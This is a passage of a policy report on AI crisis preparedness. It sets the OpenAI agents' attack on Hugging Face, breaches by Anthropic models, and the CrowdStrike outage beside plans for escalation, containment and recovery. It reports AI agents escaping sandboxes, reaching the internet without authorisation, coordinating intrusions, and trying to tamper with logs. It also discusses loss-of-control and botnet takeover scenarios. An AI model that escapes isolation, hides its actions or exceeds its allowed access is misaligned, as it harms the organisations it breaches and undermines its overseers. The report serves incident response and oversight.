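On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) traces the breaches to misconfigured tests that dated back to April. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

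Anthropic's staff had set up the tests wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents got around restrictions that were supposed to isolate them. Both developers made the same underlying mistake of letting models practise attacks in places that were less isolated than the companies believed. Meta has since reported similar intrusions by its own systems, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). When one developer discovers a fault like this, the others have good reason to check for it too. Anthropic's timing suggests that it may have done so, although its earliest breach had by then gone undisclosed for three to four months.

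### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software to companies, hospitals and governments. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft's Windows. Computers that installed it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

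CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and nobody had to search for a hidden attacker. Recovery was slow because many computers could not stay on long enough to receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person. Many also needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of the affected software was running again by 25 July.

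Staff time alone explains much of the delay. If a company has 10,000 disabled computers and 50 technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes, each technician has 50 hours of work. That is more than six working days, not counting time spent travelling or finding recovery keys.

The outage shows that a shared supplier can't restore all its customers' systems with a single repair if the fault also stops the repair from reaching them. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers could reverse a bad update quickly. But if hospitals' AI agents had already changed thousands of patient records, restoring the old model would not correct the records, and staff would have to check them much as the technicians checked computers.

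### Where the time went

The delays below run from the start of the break-in or the faulty update. A dash means that the date is unclear.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | CrowdStrike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm begins | 11 July 2026 | 19 June 2026 | April 2026 (earliest breach) | 19 July 2024 |
| Company responsible notices | 8 days | Up to 54 days | At most 4 months | Within 78 minutes |
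| Affected organisation notices or learns of it | About 2 days | 84 days | – | Almost immediately |
| Affected organisation learns who is responsible | 9–10 days | 84 days | – | Same day |
| Containment | About 2 days at Hugging Face; OpenAI begins stopping its tests after 8 | Security work under way after 87 days | – | 78 minutes to withdraw the update; 6 days to restore about 97% |
| Public learns of it | 5 days; OpenAI's role after 10 | About 3 months | 3–4 months | Same day |

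No single improvement would have helped in every case. Australia needed an earlier and clearer message, while CrowdStrike's customers knew about their problem at once and needed more people to fix it. OpenAI's greatest loss of time came before the break-in, between the first warnings in May and the decision to resume testing in July, so it doesn't appear in the table.

### After the reforms

OpenAI's new procedures had an early test in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November. The state alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

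If the allegation is true, detection had improved far more than the response. Two hours is four times the limit OpenAI had announced in August, although that limit covers only the most severe alerts. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 300 more actions in two hours while people decided what to do. OpenAI had also said in August that it eventually wanted severe alerts to shut down a run automatically. That would speed up the response, but false alarms would interrupt more work.

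California accuses OpenAI of public nuisance and unfair competition, and wants the court to impose penalties and order changes. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has faced the same problem and that the suit appears to single it out. The court has not yet ruled.

Later in the autumn, officials faced the opposite problem, when people suspected AI was behind failures that had other causes. In November, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase all had technical disruptions. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. He also said he was 98% certain the incidents were not cyberattacks. The aviation agency's problem involved a router installation, JPMorgan's involved a software bug,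 and Microsoft's involved a shortage of network capacity.

Outages at several large organisations in one month can easily look connected. A minister who took the apparent link seriously might order companies to switch off AI systems that were working properly, so officials need a quick way to check whether the outages share a cause. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to trace one real attack to its source, even with detailed records on both sides.

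### Were any of these incidents systemic?

The CrowdStrike outage clearly meets three of Hacker and colleagues' four criteria: scale, collective harm and complexity. It affected millions of machines, stranded passengers whose own computers worked, and spread disruption through airlines' schedules. Most of the machines could be repaired, so the outage was not irreversible in the way a permanent loss of trust or a large loss of life would be.

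The Hugging Face attack meets only the criterion of complexity. Agents in separate sandboxes shared discoveries and divided up work, which made their behaviour hard to predict from testing any one agent. But the harm was small. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and software that other organisations download. If they had altered a popular model, the fault could have spread to everyone who installed it.

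The Medicare breach and Anthropic's tests were even smaller. Companies and agencies could handle each of the three AI incidents with ordinary procedures, though slowly. The incidents are evidence of weak detection and notification, but we can infer very little from them about how often AI failures cascade.

The incidents look somewhat different when considered together. California also alleges that OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, according to Inc. Russia (2026). An Australian health agency and an American software company would not normally compare their security records. If each had looked only at its own, it would have seen an isolated intrusion and missed that OpenAI's research programme was a danger to both. Because the risk to both came from the same source, the incidents have the structure of a correlated failure, though they have not so far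 caused the harm associated with one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July attack showed that agents can build on one another's discoveries without instructions, which supports part of his argument but not his timetable. Hugging Face removed the agents within days, using tools it already had or could download.

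### The incidents that nobody has disclosed

Researchers can study only the incidents that someone has noticed and made public, and these may be a small and unusual share of the total. California says that when it sued OpenAI, the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of these may turn out to be trivial, so neither figure reliably measures how often agents cause harm.

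The public record can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two developers each have agents that cause 100 incidents in total. The first developer monitors its agents closely, finds 60 incidents and publishes 30. The second finds 10 and publishes them all. A count of published incidents would make the first developer look three times as dangerous. Penalties based on such counts could discourage companies from looking for incidents.

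Published detection delays are probably shorter than typical ones, for a similar reason. A 2026 breach that takes two years to discover cannot be among the published cases yet. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old records after a different attack, and nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything before the email. The published cases may also be more serious than most, since journalists and officials take more interest in a breach of a government website than in a failed login.

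Outside investigators have had limited access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Greenblatt (2026), in a post with the same title, says that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that some tried to tamper with logs. He also notes that OpenAI chose the period the team examined, 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore excluded the missed warnings in May and June, as well as most of the time agents spent in OpenAI's own networks. The public knows about the worst failures of response mainly from OpenAI's own account, which is fairly self-critical.

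METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

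In all the AI cases here, the developers also kept records of their agents' actions and eventually admitted responsibility, and a criminal would do neither. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running on a criminal's copy of an open-weight model, there would have been no alert at OpenAI on 19 July, and Hugging Face might still not know who had attacked it.

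## What does preparing for an AI crisis consist of?

Preparing for an AI crisis mostly means deciding beforehand who will act, what information they will need and what the law will let them do. California, New York and the EU have all created duties to report incidents, but The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that "reporting is not response". Someone still has to stop an attack and keep essential services running, possibly before anyone knows who is responsible for it.

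### An attack on payments

Suppose criminals use AI agents to attack the companies that process card payments in Belgium, the Netherlands and the UK. Some of the agents run on a commercial developer's servers, through stolen customer accounts. The others use an open-weight model on rented computers. At 9 a.m. on a Friday, 2% of card payments in Belgium fail instead of the usual 0.5%. By noon, most cards have stopped working in all three countries.

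The table lists what governments and companies would have to do, in roughly the order they would need to do it.

| Function | Who acts | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Payment companies, the AI developer, cybersecurity agencies | Monitoring, and contacts who answer at any hour |
| Attribute | Company investigators, police, intelligence services | Records from several companies and the right to see them |
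| Escalate | Duty officers at regulators and agencies | Thresholds agreed in advance |
| Decide who leads | Heads of government, finance ministries, central banks | A named lead department in each country |
| Contain | The developer, server companies, payment companies | Legal power to order a suspension, and a tested way to carry it out |
| Keep services running | Banks, shops, central banks | Cash, offline payments and staff who have practised using them |
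| Inform the public | Central banks, ministers, broadcasters, chatbot developers | Prepared messages and channels that still work |
| Recover | Payment companies and banks | Clean backups, technicians, rules on who bears the losses |
| Learn | Independent investigators | Preserved records and access to them |

### Detecting the attack

Banks would notice the failed payments within minutes, but they couldn't tell from a declined card that AI agents were involved. The developer might notice odd requests from the stolen accounts without knowing that cards had stopped working in Belgium. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this detection asymmetry. For most types of AI incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the early signs. Developers have the least incentive to report them, and often can't tell whether any harm followed.

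*AI Emergency Preparedness* proposes three ways for the US government to learn what developers know: regular interviews with their researchers, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors who work inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The study bases its advice on three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system speeds up its own development and escapes control, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around an open-weight model's safeguards to design biological weapons. Talking to developers' employees makes sense because they would often be the first to see such dangers coming. These measures would help less with the payment attack, because the stolen accounts might look ordinary and no developer monitors copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

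Detection would be harder still if the agents had escaped from a developer instead of working for criminals. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments help track computing resources.

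The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. But people will struggle to notice deception by a model that is good at it. Simpler technical signs may be more useful, such as the unauthorised internet access that a team at OpenAI noticed in May 2026. CLTR has built a prototype "observatory" to find worrying autonomous behaviour in the real world.

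### Attributing it

Investigators would first have to establish whether the failures in the three countries share a cause, and then who is behind them. Both tasks depend on comparing records from different companies. Some leading AI developers have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to their models and dangerous capabilities, but according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. The banks in the payment attack would also need some of this information, and the developers would need the banks' records.

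Developers who share data with each other would still miss attacks that use open-weight models. Gomez and colleagues examined a group of Russian influence campaigns that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had uncovered. They concluded that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern.

Much of the response can begin before anyone identifies the culprit. The World Health Organization's rules require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. Payment companies could similarly isolate their networks on Friday morning and leave investigators to determine later whether criminals, a hostile state or an escaped AI system had attacked them. Identifying the culprit matters more for stopping the attack at its source, because only the right developer can close the stolen accounts.

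### Escalating

A warning also has to reach someone with the authority to act. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a junior US official who learns of a dangerous AI system but doesn't know whom to tell, or whose superior doesn't understand why AI that can do AI research might threaten national security. The paper recommends agreeing in advance on the conditions that activate an emergency plan. A year later, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds of this kind for loss of control.

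Gomez and colleagues have drafted criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. In simplified form, an assessor asks:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident out of scope, as military uses often are?
3. Did a model help someone with weapons of mass destruction, did somebody steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
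4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it done harm, and is the harm at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer help, and "discard" if the incident needs no international response.

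At nine o'clock on Friday, an assessor would discard the payment attack because it had done little harm and affected only one country. By noon it would clearly be severe and international, but the first question, whether AI was a cause, could still delay its assessment. Assessors may express how confident they are that AI was a cause, but when Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria, they discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which AI's role was unconfirmed. AI's role in the payment attack might also remain unconfirmed until at least the weekend.

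Officials can avoid this delay by relying first on rules that don't mention AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets thresholds for serious technical incidents in finance, including harm to more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and effects in at least two member states. By noon, the attack would have met the client and country thresholds. Financial authorities could begin responding, and AI specialists could join them as evidence arrived.

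In the trial, Gomez and colleagues classified five of the ten incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. Grouping related cases helped with the sexual images that Grok produced, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, because each image looked minor on its own.

The trial is better evidence of gaps in the criteria than of their reliability, since the same team wrote and applied them. The team escalated the Grok images and a case of psychological harm to chatbot users because the combined harm seemed severe. Yet neither case reached level four in any single category when the team used the scale's numerical descriptions, so the results depended partly on judgement, and other assessors might have decided differently.

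The rule for immediate escalation is probably the most useful part because it covers some dangers before anyone has been harmed, much as a single case of smallpox triggers an international health alert. In May 2026, well before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that its agents had reached the internet, which would arguably have counted as a loss of developer control under this rule.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a different approach to early warning, in which a developer explains why a model does not threaten national security before releasing it. The developer would then have 24 hours to report any discovery that weakened a claim in that explanation, so that a government agency could coordinate containment. For example, if the developer had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet, it would have to report the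 first one that did.

Neither approach works well for harm that is always present. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If their existence counted as an emergency, the emergency would never end. Gomez and colleagues would instead set off an alarm when the figure rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A rise from 0.07% to 0.1% would mean about 214,000 more people, which officials should want to know about. But developers would first have to agree on definitions and publish figures regularly, and they currently do neither.

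### Deciding who leads

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. Finance ministries, central banks, cybersecurity agencies, the police and AI regulators would all have some claim to lead the response to the payment attack. Arguing over which of them should lead would delay the response.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends a dedicated US office, modelled on the White House office for pandemics, to write plans, keep in touch with developers and alert the president. That office would be the obvious place to call, but it would not run the payment system. Paddy McGuinness, a former British deputy national security adviser, told a UK parliamentary committee that government departments have to lead on resilience because they hold the legal powers and oversee the relevant public bodies. He also warned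 against concentrating everything in one place. A sensible compromise would be for the finance ministry to lead the response to the payment attack while an AI office supplied expertise and contacts.

China includes AI emergencies in its general emergency response system. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

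Governments can coordinate internationally without first agreeing a treaty on AI. Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to cover financial shocks involving AI. The board would be suited to handling the payment attack because its members, which include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, already work together. However, it could not give orders to AI developers, so each government would still need its own powers.

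### Containing it

Payment companies would disconnect the affected machines, the developer would close the stolen accounts, and the companies that rent out computers would shut down those running the open-weight model. The criminals could then move their copies of the model to another provider, perhaps in a country whose authorities don't cooperate. Containment could therefore stop part of the attack quickly but the rest only temporarily.

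CLTR's *Preparing for AI security incidents* (September 2025) argues that the UK lacks the legal powers for this work. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that ministers might pull old legal levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". The paper makes 34 proposals for a future AI law. Under that law, ministers could demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in an emergency.

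Gevao, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, lists the four aims of CLTR's plan as anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. Prevention includes managing known risks in companies, so TIME seems to oversimplify a little in presenting the plan as an alternative to regulating models. The plan has a practical limit, because a British minister could probably block access to an American model within the UK more easily than make its developer act outside the UK.

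The US government used a containment power in June 2026 without a declared emergency. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June the commerce secretary used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that the order forced Anthropic to disable the models, and that access to one of them, Fable 5, returned on 1 July with nationality checks. The other, Mythos 5, remained limited to approved organisations.

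The episode suggests that a government can stop a model running on its developer's servers within days, even under a law written for another purpose. The policy behind the order was much less clear. Lawfare describes several policy changes in one month, and Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that in August five senators asked what standards the administration used to restrict models. A plan written beforehand could set such standards and limit how long a restriction may last.

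Disabling the whole model would also be a poor first step in the payment attack. It would stop the agents on stolen accounts but not those using open-weight models. It could also take away a tool that the payment companies' security teams were using, much as safety filters hampered Hugging Face's investigators in July. The developer should start by closing the stolen accounts. Disabling the model would make more sense if the criminals were opening accounts faster than the developer could close them.

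If an AI system is escaping control, *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends that within 48 hours the US government stop the system's further development, secure its weights and bring together AI and national security experts. The study recommends ways to prevent the theft or publication of weights, but offers little for responding afterwards.

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Vermeer, also at RAND, considers tools for use against a hostile AI that has spread around the world, including specialised AI programs that would hunt it down. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that countries acting alone at short notice could make matters worse. Containment plans are therefore most likely to help early, while the system still depends on machines that people can identify and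 switch off.

### Keeping services running and informing the public

While engineers contain the attack, people still need food, fuel and medicine. Suppose that 40 million households each need €30 a day in cash, and that cash machines normally dispense €300 million a day. The machines would have to dispense €1.2 billion a day, four times the normal amount. The central bank may have enough banknotes in its vaults, but it also needs vans and drivers to deliver them.

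Offline card payments would reduce the need for cash. A shop's terminal records the payment and the bank collects the money later, so someone bears the loss if the customer's account is empty. Banks, shops and the government could agree in advance that shops may accept up to €50 a day this way and that the state will share the losses. Such an agreement takes little work to write but would be hard to negotiate in an afternoon.

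Good fallbacks also give officials more freedom to contain an attack. A minister who knows that shops can work offline for three days will be more willing to disconnect a payment network on uncertain evidence. Gruetzemacher's (2026) proposed framework for loss-of-control incidents likewise combines response with resilience, by which he means preparing infrastructure and institutions to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

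The public needs to know which payments work and when to expect more news. AI makes it harder to keep people informed because anyone can use it to forge a video of a central bank governor announcing that savings are gone. Many people will also ask a chatbot, whose information may be hours out of date. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes recommendations that chatbots carry prominent warnings when users ask about unfolding events and that the government use chatbots to spread accurate information.

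Showing chatbot users a warning with a link to the central bank's latest statement would be relatively safe. Letting ministers dictate a chatbot's answers would be riskier, since early official statements are often wrong. Radio and printed notices in shops would still be useful, because a popular chatbot might run on the suspended model.

### Recovering and learning

Gomez and colleagues' assessors judge whether harm is reversible by asking separately about containing the incident, regaining control, repairing the technology and restoring society to its earlier state. These four questions are also a useful checklist for recovery. By Monday the payment companies might have expelled the agents and restarted their machines while millions of people were still withdrawing cash because they no longer trusted their cards.

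Restarting too soon can cause further problems, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents quickly replaced their message board. Payment companies would need to know how the criminals got in before reconnecting, or they might have to shut down again.

Banks would also have to sort out the weekend's payments. If shops took 60 million offline payments and customers disputed 0.1% of them, staff would have 60,000 cases to check. At 20 minutes each, that is 20,000 hours, or a week's work for 500 people. AI could speed up the checking, but a bank might reasonably hesitate to use the type of system that had just attacked it.

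To learn from the attack, investigators need records and the authority to examine them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would let a US agency obtain the information it needs and then make security demands of all relevant AI providers, including those that had no incident. The power to make such demands could have been useful in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic turned out to have similar weaknesses. Somebody then has to change the plans to reflect what was learned. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) advises organisations to test a finished plan, train people to use it, record the lessons and update it.

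### Why nobody pays for coordination

The response to the payment attack could fail even if each organisation had a good plan, because the plans might not fit together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that leading developers' safety policies have this weakness. They specify what a developer will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but not what server companies, banks or governments will do next. In a crisis, these organisations would be discussing this for the first time or guessing what the others intend to do.

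Mengesha attributes the gap to the incentives of those who would have to close it. Developers profit from speed, and a public promise to stop at a certain point reduces their freedom and their bargaining power with regulators. A payment company that maintains spare capacity pays the full cost, though much of the benefit goes to others. Governments hesitate to reveal weaknesses to rival states. All of them would have to spend money choosing warning signs and keeping them current, and all would lose credibility through false alarms. Each therefore has a reason to wait for others to organise the response.

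He also cites experiments in which players can pay into a fund to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapses when they don't know how much money the fund needs, even though they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Organisations that disagree about when AI becomes dangerous may behave the same way.

One proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a list of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. Developers, server companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Access to the plans could be limited to the organisations that need them.

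The developer in the payment attack might promise to close suspicious accounts once a cybersecurity agency confirms an attack, while the agency might promise to confirm an attack once the developer has supplied its records. Both plans look reasonable, but each organisation would be waiting for the other. A registry could quickly expose this problem, long before a crisis.

Britain once had something similar for war, the War Book, which set out what each government department would do if war began. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, notes that the 1939 edition depended on existing emergency powers and on earlier War Books going back to 1911. A new registry would probably take years to become as useful.

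### Would the registry's incentives work?

Mengesha wants to reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also deposit a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when they had promised to.

Suppose a developer has promised to shut down its model for a day, which would cost it €20 million. It has deposited a €30 million bond that it forfeits if the authority proves it broke the promise, but it sees only a 50% chance that the authority could do so. Breaking the promise then has an expected cost of €15 million, so the developer saves €5 million by keeping the model running. The bond would have to exceed €40 million to make breaking the promise more expensive than keeping it. In general, the bond must be larger than the cost of keeping the promise divided by the chance that the authority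 can prove a breach.

A large bond makes companies keep their promises, but it also encourages them to promise less. If the developer files a strict condition that is likely to occur once in ten years, it can expect to pay an average of €2 million a year for shutdowns, compared with €200,000 for a lax condition that is likely to occur once in a hundred years. The reward for the stricter plan would therefore have to be worth at least €1.8 million a year more. Mengesha's proposal ties rewards to the quality of plans, so it could work if the authority can judge how strict each condition is. This would be fairly easy for "more than 20% of payments fail for an hour" and much harder for "a serious loss of control".

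The rewards would also affect organisations unequally. Computing power would matter less to large developers, which already have it, and a government agency has no reason to fear losing a bond deposited with another part of the same government. Agencies would instead need a legal duty or pressure from parliament. Developers may value lighter regulation most, but if a poor plan earned it, the public would have less prevention and little preparedness.

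Publishing plans also doesn't remove the temptation to let others pay. In the experiments Mengesha cites, the players' problem was uncertainty about the disaster, but a registry mainly reduces uncertainty about what other organisations will do. He acknowledges other risks, including companies that file plans they can't or won't carry out and officials who mistake a filed plan for readiness. Written evidence to the UK Parliament on a cybersecurity bill makes the similar point that organisations can comply with standards and pass audits but still be unable to respond to an attack.

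Mengesha's minimum version is therefore more convincing than the full one. It needs only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. It could start in one country or one industry, such as payments, and would be useful even if some companies stayed out. The authority could add bonds and rewards once exercises had shown which plans worked.

### Measures that need no emergency

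Many useful measures don't require anyone to declare a crisis. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that disruptive AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, which would make everyday resilience more important than a plan for one dramatic event.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, takes a model's capabilities and spread as given and groups such measures by how they reduce the harm. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend itself so that a harmful use does no damage, or remedy the damage afterwards.

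| Approach | Attack on payments | AI-assisted biological attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid | Prosecute people who sell stolen accounts | Investigate groups that seek dangerous pathogens |
| Defend | Repair software flaws; divide networks into separate parts | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Remedy | Switch to cash and offline payments; restore backups | Detect the outbreak early; treat patients; distribute protective equipment |

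Mengesha objects that such broad frameworks don't settle how to implement the measures. That's fair, though some of the measures already exist. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check customers' orders against a list of dangerous sequences, which hinders attackers whichever AI model they used. But *AI Emergency Preparedness* warns that AI might design pathogens whose sequences don't resemble those on the list, so screening would have to improve along with the models.

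Variety among suppliers also helps, but less than it first appears. Suppose a shop can use either of two payment companies, each of which fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both companies fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If the correlation between the failures is only 0.1, perhaps because the companies use some of the same software, both fail on the same day about once in two and a half years. A shop that pays for a second supplier should therefore check which software, servers and AI models the two share.

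Manual procedures are less likely to share a fault with the AI systems they replace, but they deteriorate when nobody uses them. A hospital that keeps paper forms as a backup still needs nurses who know how to fill them in. It could check that they do by working on paper for one quiet shift every few months.

Bengio and colleagues found that efforts to build resilience against AI risks are uneven and largely untested. Some of these efforts are easy to test. A payment company can switch to its backup system on a quiet Sunday night and count how many payments fail, and a central bank can time how long it takes to deliver extra cash. It is much harder to test whether several governments could stop copies of an open-weight model from moving between countries, and a good result in the payment company's test would not show that they could.

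## What do earlier crises and exercises show about preparedness?

No government has yet had to manage a national AI crisis, so the evidence on whether preparation works comes mostly from other emergencies and from exercises. In a March 2026 Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic. A British public inquiry has examined the country's pandemic preparations in much more detail. Since 2024, officials in several countries have rehearsed AI crises involving fictional AI models and attackers.

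### Three crises

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands money to unlock them. The table summarises Chatham House's account of the three crises, with some details from the British inquiry about the Covid-19 response.

| Crisis | In place beforehand | Improvised | What worked | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | Bailouts and bank guarantees on a huge scale | Institutions with money and legal powers acted quickly | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value |
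| WannaCry, 2017 | A new National Cyber Security Centre in Britain; contacts among security experts | Most of the information-sharing; precautionary shutdowns by hospitals | A researcher stopped the spread within a day | £92 million for the National Health Service (NHS); about $8 billion worldwide |
| Covid-19 | The World Health Organization's alert procedures; national influenza plans | Lockdowns; in Britain, mass testing and contact tracing | Vaccines; early testing and tracing in some countries | More than 7 million recorded deaths; estimates of excess deaths run from 19 to 36 million |

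The figure for the financial crisis is at the low end of published estimates.

The response to the 2008 financial crisis was fast because organisations with money and legal powers already existed. Central banks lent to banks that nobody else would lend to, and governments guaranteed debts and rescued failing firms. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. It also says that officials understood how financial contagion worked. This seems overstated, since banks stopped lending to one another partly because nobody knew which of them held the worst mortgages.

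WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. Informal information sharing between security companies and the National Cyber Security Centre worked well, even though the centre was new. The hospitals did worse, and some switched off their own systems because central advice came too late. That evening an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering an internet domain name. But the attackers had used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Installing the update would have protected hospitals better than any crisis plan, so WannaCry is at least as strong an argument for routine maintenance as for preparedness.

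Chatham House judges all three cases mainly by whether lasting reform followed. The financial crisis counts as a success because it led to new rules and institutions, despite the enormous losses. This standard makes sense in a paper about how to break a diplomatic deadlock, but it provides weaker evidence that preparation reduces harm. A country that handled a shock so well that nobody saw a need for reform would look like a failure. Three cases are also too few to separate the effect of preparation from other differences, such as how hard each threat was to stop.

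The paper's best evidence that preparation speeds up agreement is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. American officials had drafted an amendment years before there was enough political support for it, so negotiators already had a text when the support came. Chatham House recommends similar "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI, with separate parts that governments could combine to suit the crisis. But it says that states would have to settle their main obligations when they write the first draft. That would be difficult for the United States and China, whose disagreement is the reason for the deadlock.

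### From single banks to the whole system

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own. They focused mainly on its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. If a bank has lent €100 billion, using €92 billion from depositors and other creditors and €8 billion in capital, it can lose €8 billion before its creditors lose anything.

In a stress test, a supervisor estimates what an imaginary recession would do to a bank's capital. If 5% of its loans became worthless, the bank might have €3 billion of capital left and could carry on. But ten similar banks might all sell assets at once to raise money, which would push prices down. If the fall in prices cost each bank another €4 billion, all ten would be insolvent, although each had seemed safe when tested alone. Supervisors who watch the whole system look for losses of this kind.

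Reforms such as the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital, brought more oversight, more data and earlier warnings. Chatham House also describes a system that scores the world's most important banks on their size, complexity, business abroad and links to other financial firms, and on how hard their services would be to replace. A score above a threshold automatically triggers closer supervision and requirements to do more planning and hold extra capital.

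Much of this has a possible counterpart in AI.

| Bank supervision | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular data on banks' loans and debts | A register of the essential services that use each model | A supplier may change the model inside a product without telling the customer |
| Stress tests | Tests of how services would cope if a shared model failed | There is no common unit of loss, such as euros |
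| Capital buffers | Spare staff, backup systems and manual procedures | Each helps with only some kinds of failure |
| Extra duties for the most important banks | Extra duties for models that many essential services depend on | The AI Act's threshold measures training, not dependence |
| Emergency loans from a central bank | None | Nobody can create trained staff or working software overnight |

Stress tests are probably the easiest part to copy. Suppose ten hospitals each plan to send a fifth of their patients to the others if their AI tools fail. Each would pass if tested alone, because the other nine could share its extra patients. But if all ten lost the same model at once, none could send patients to the others. A health ministry could discover this by reading the ten plans together, without predicting why the model might fail.

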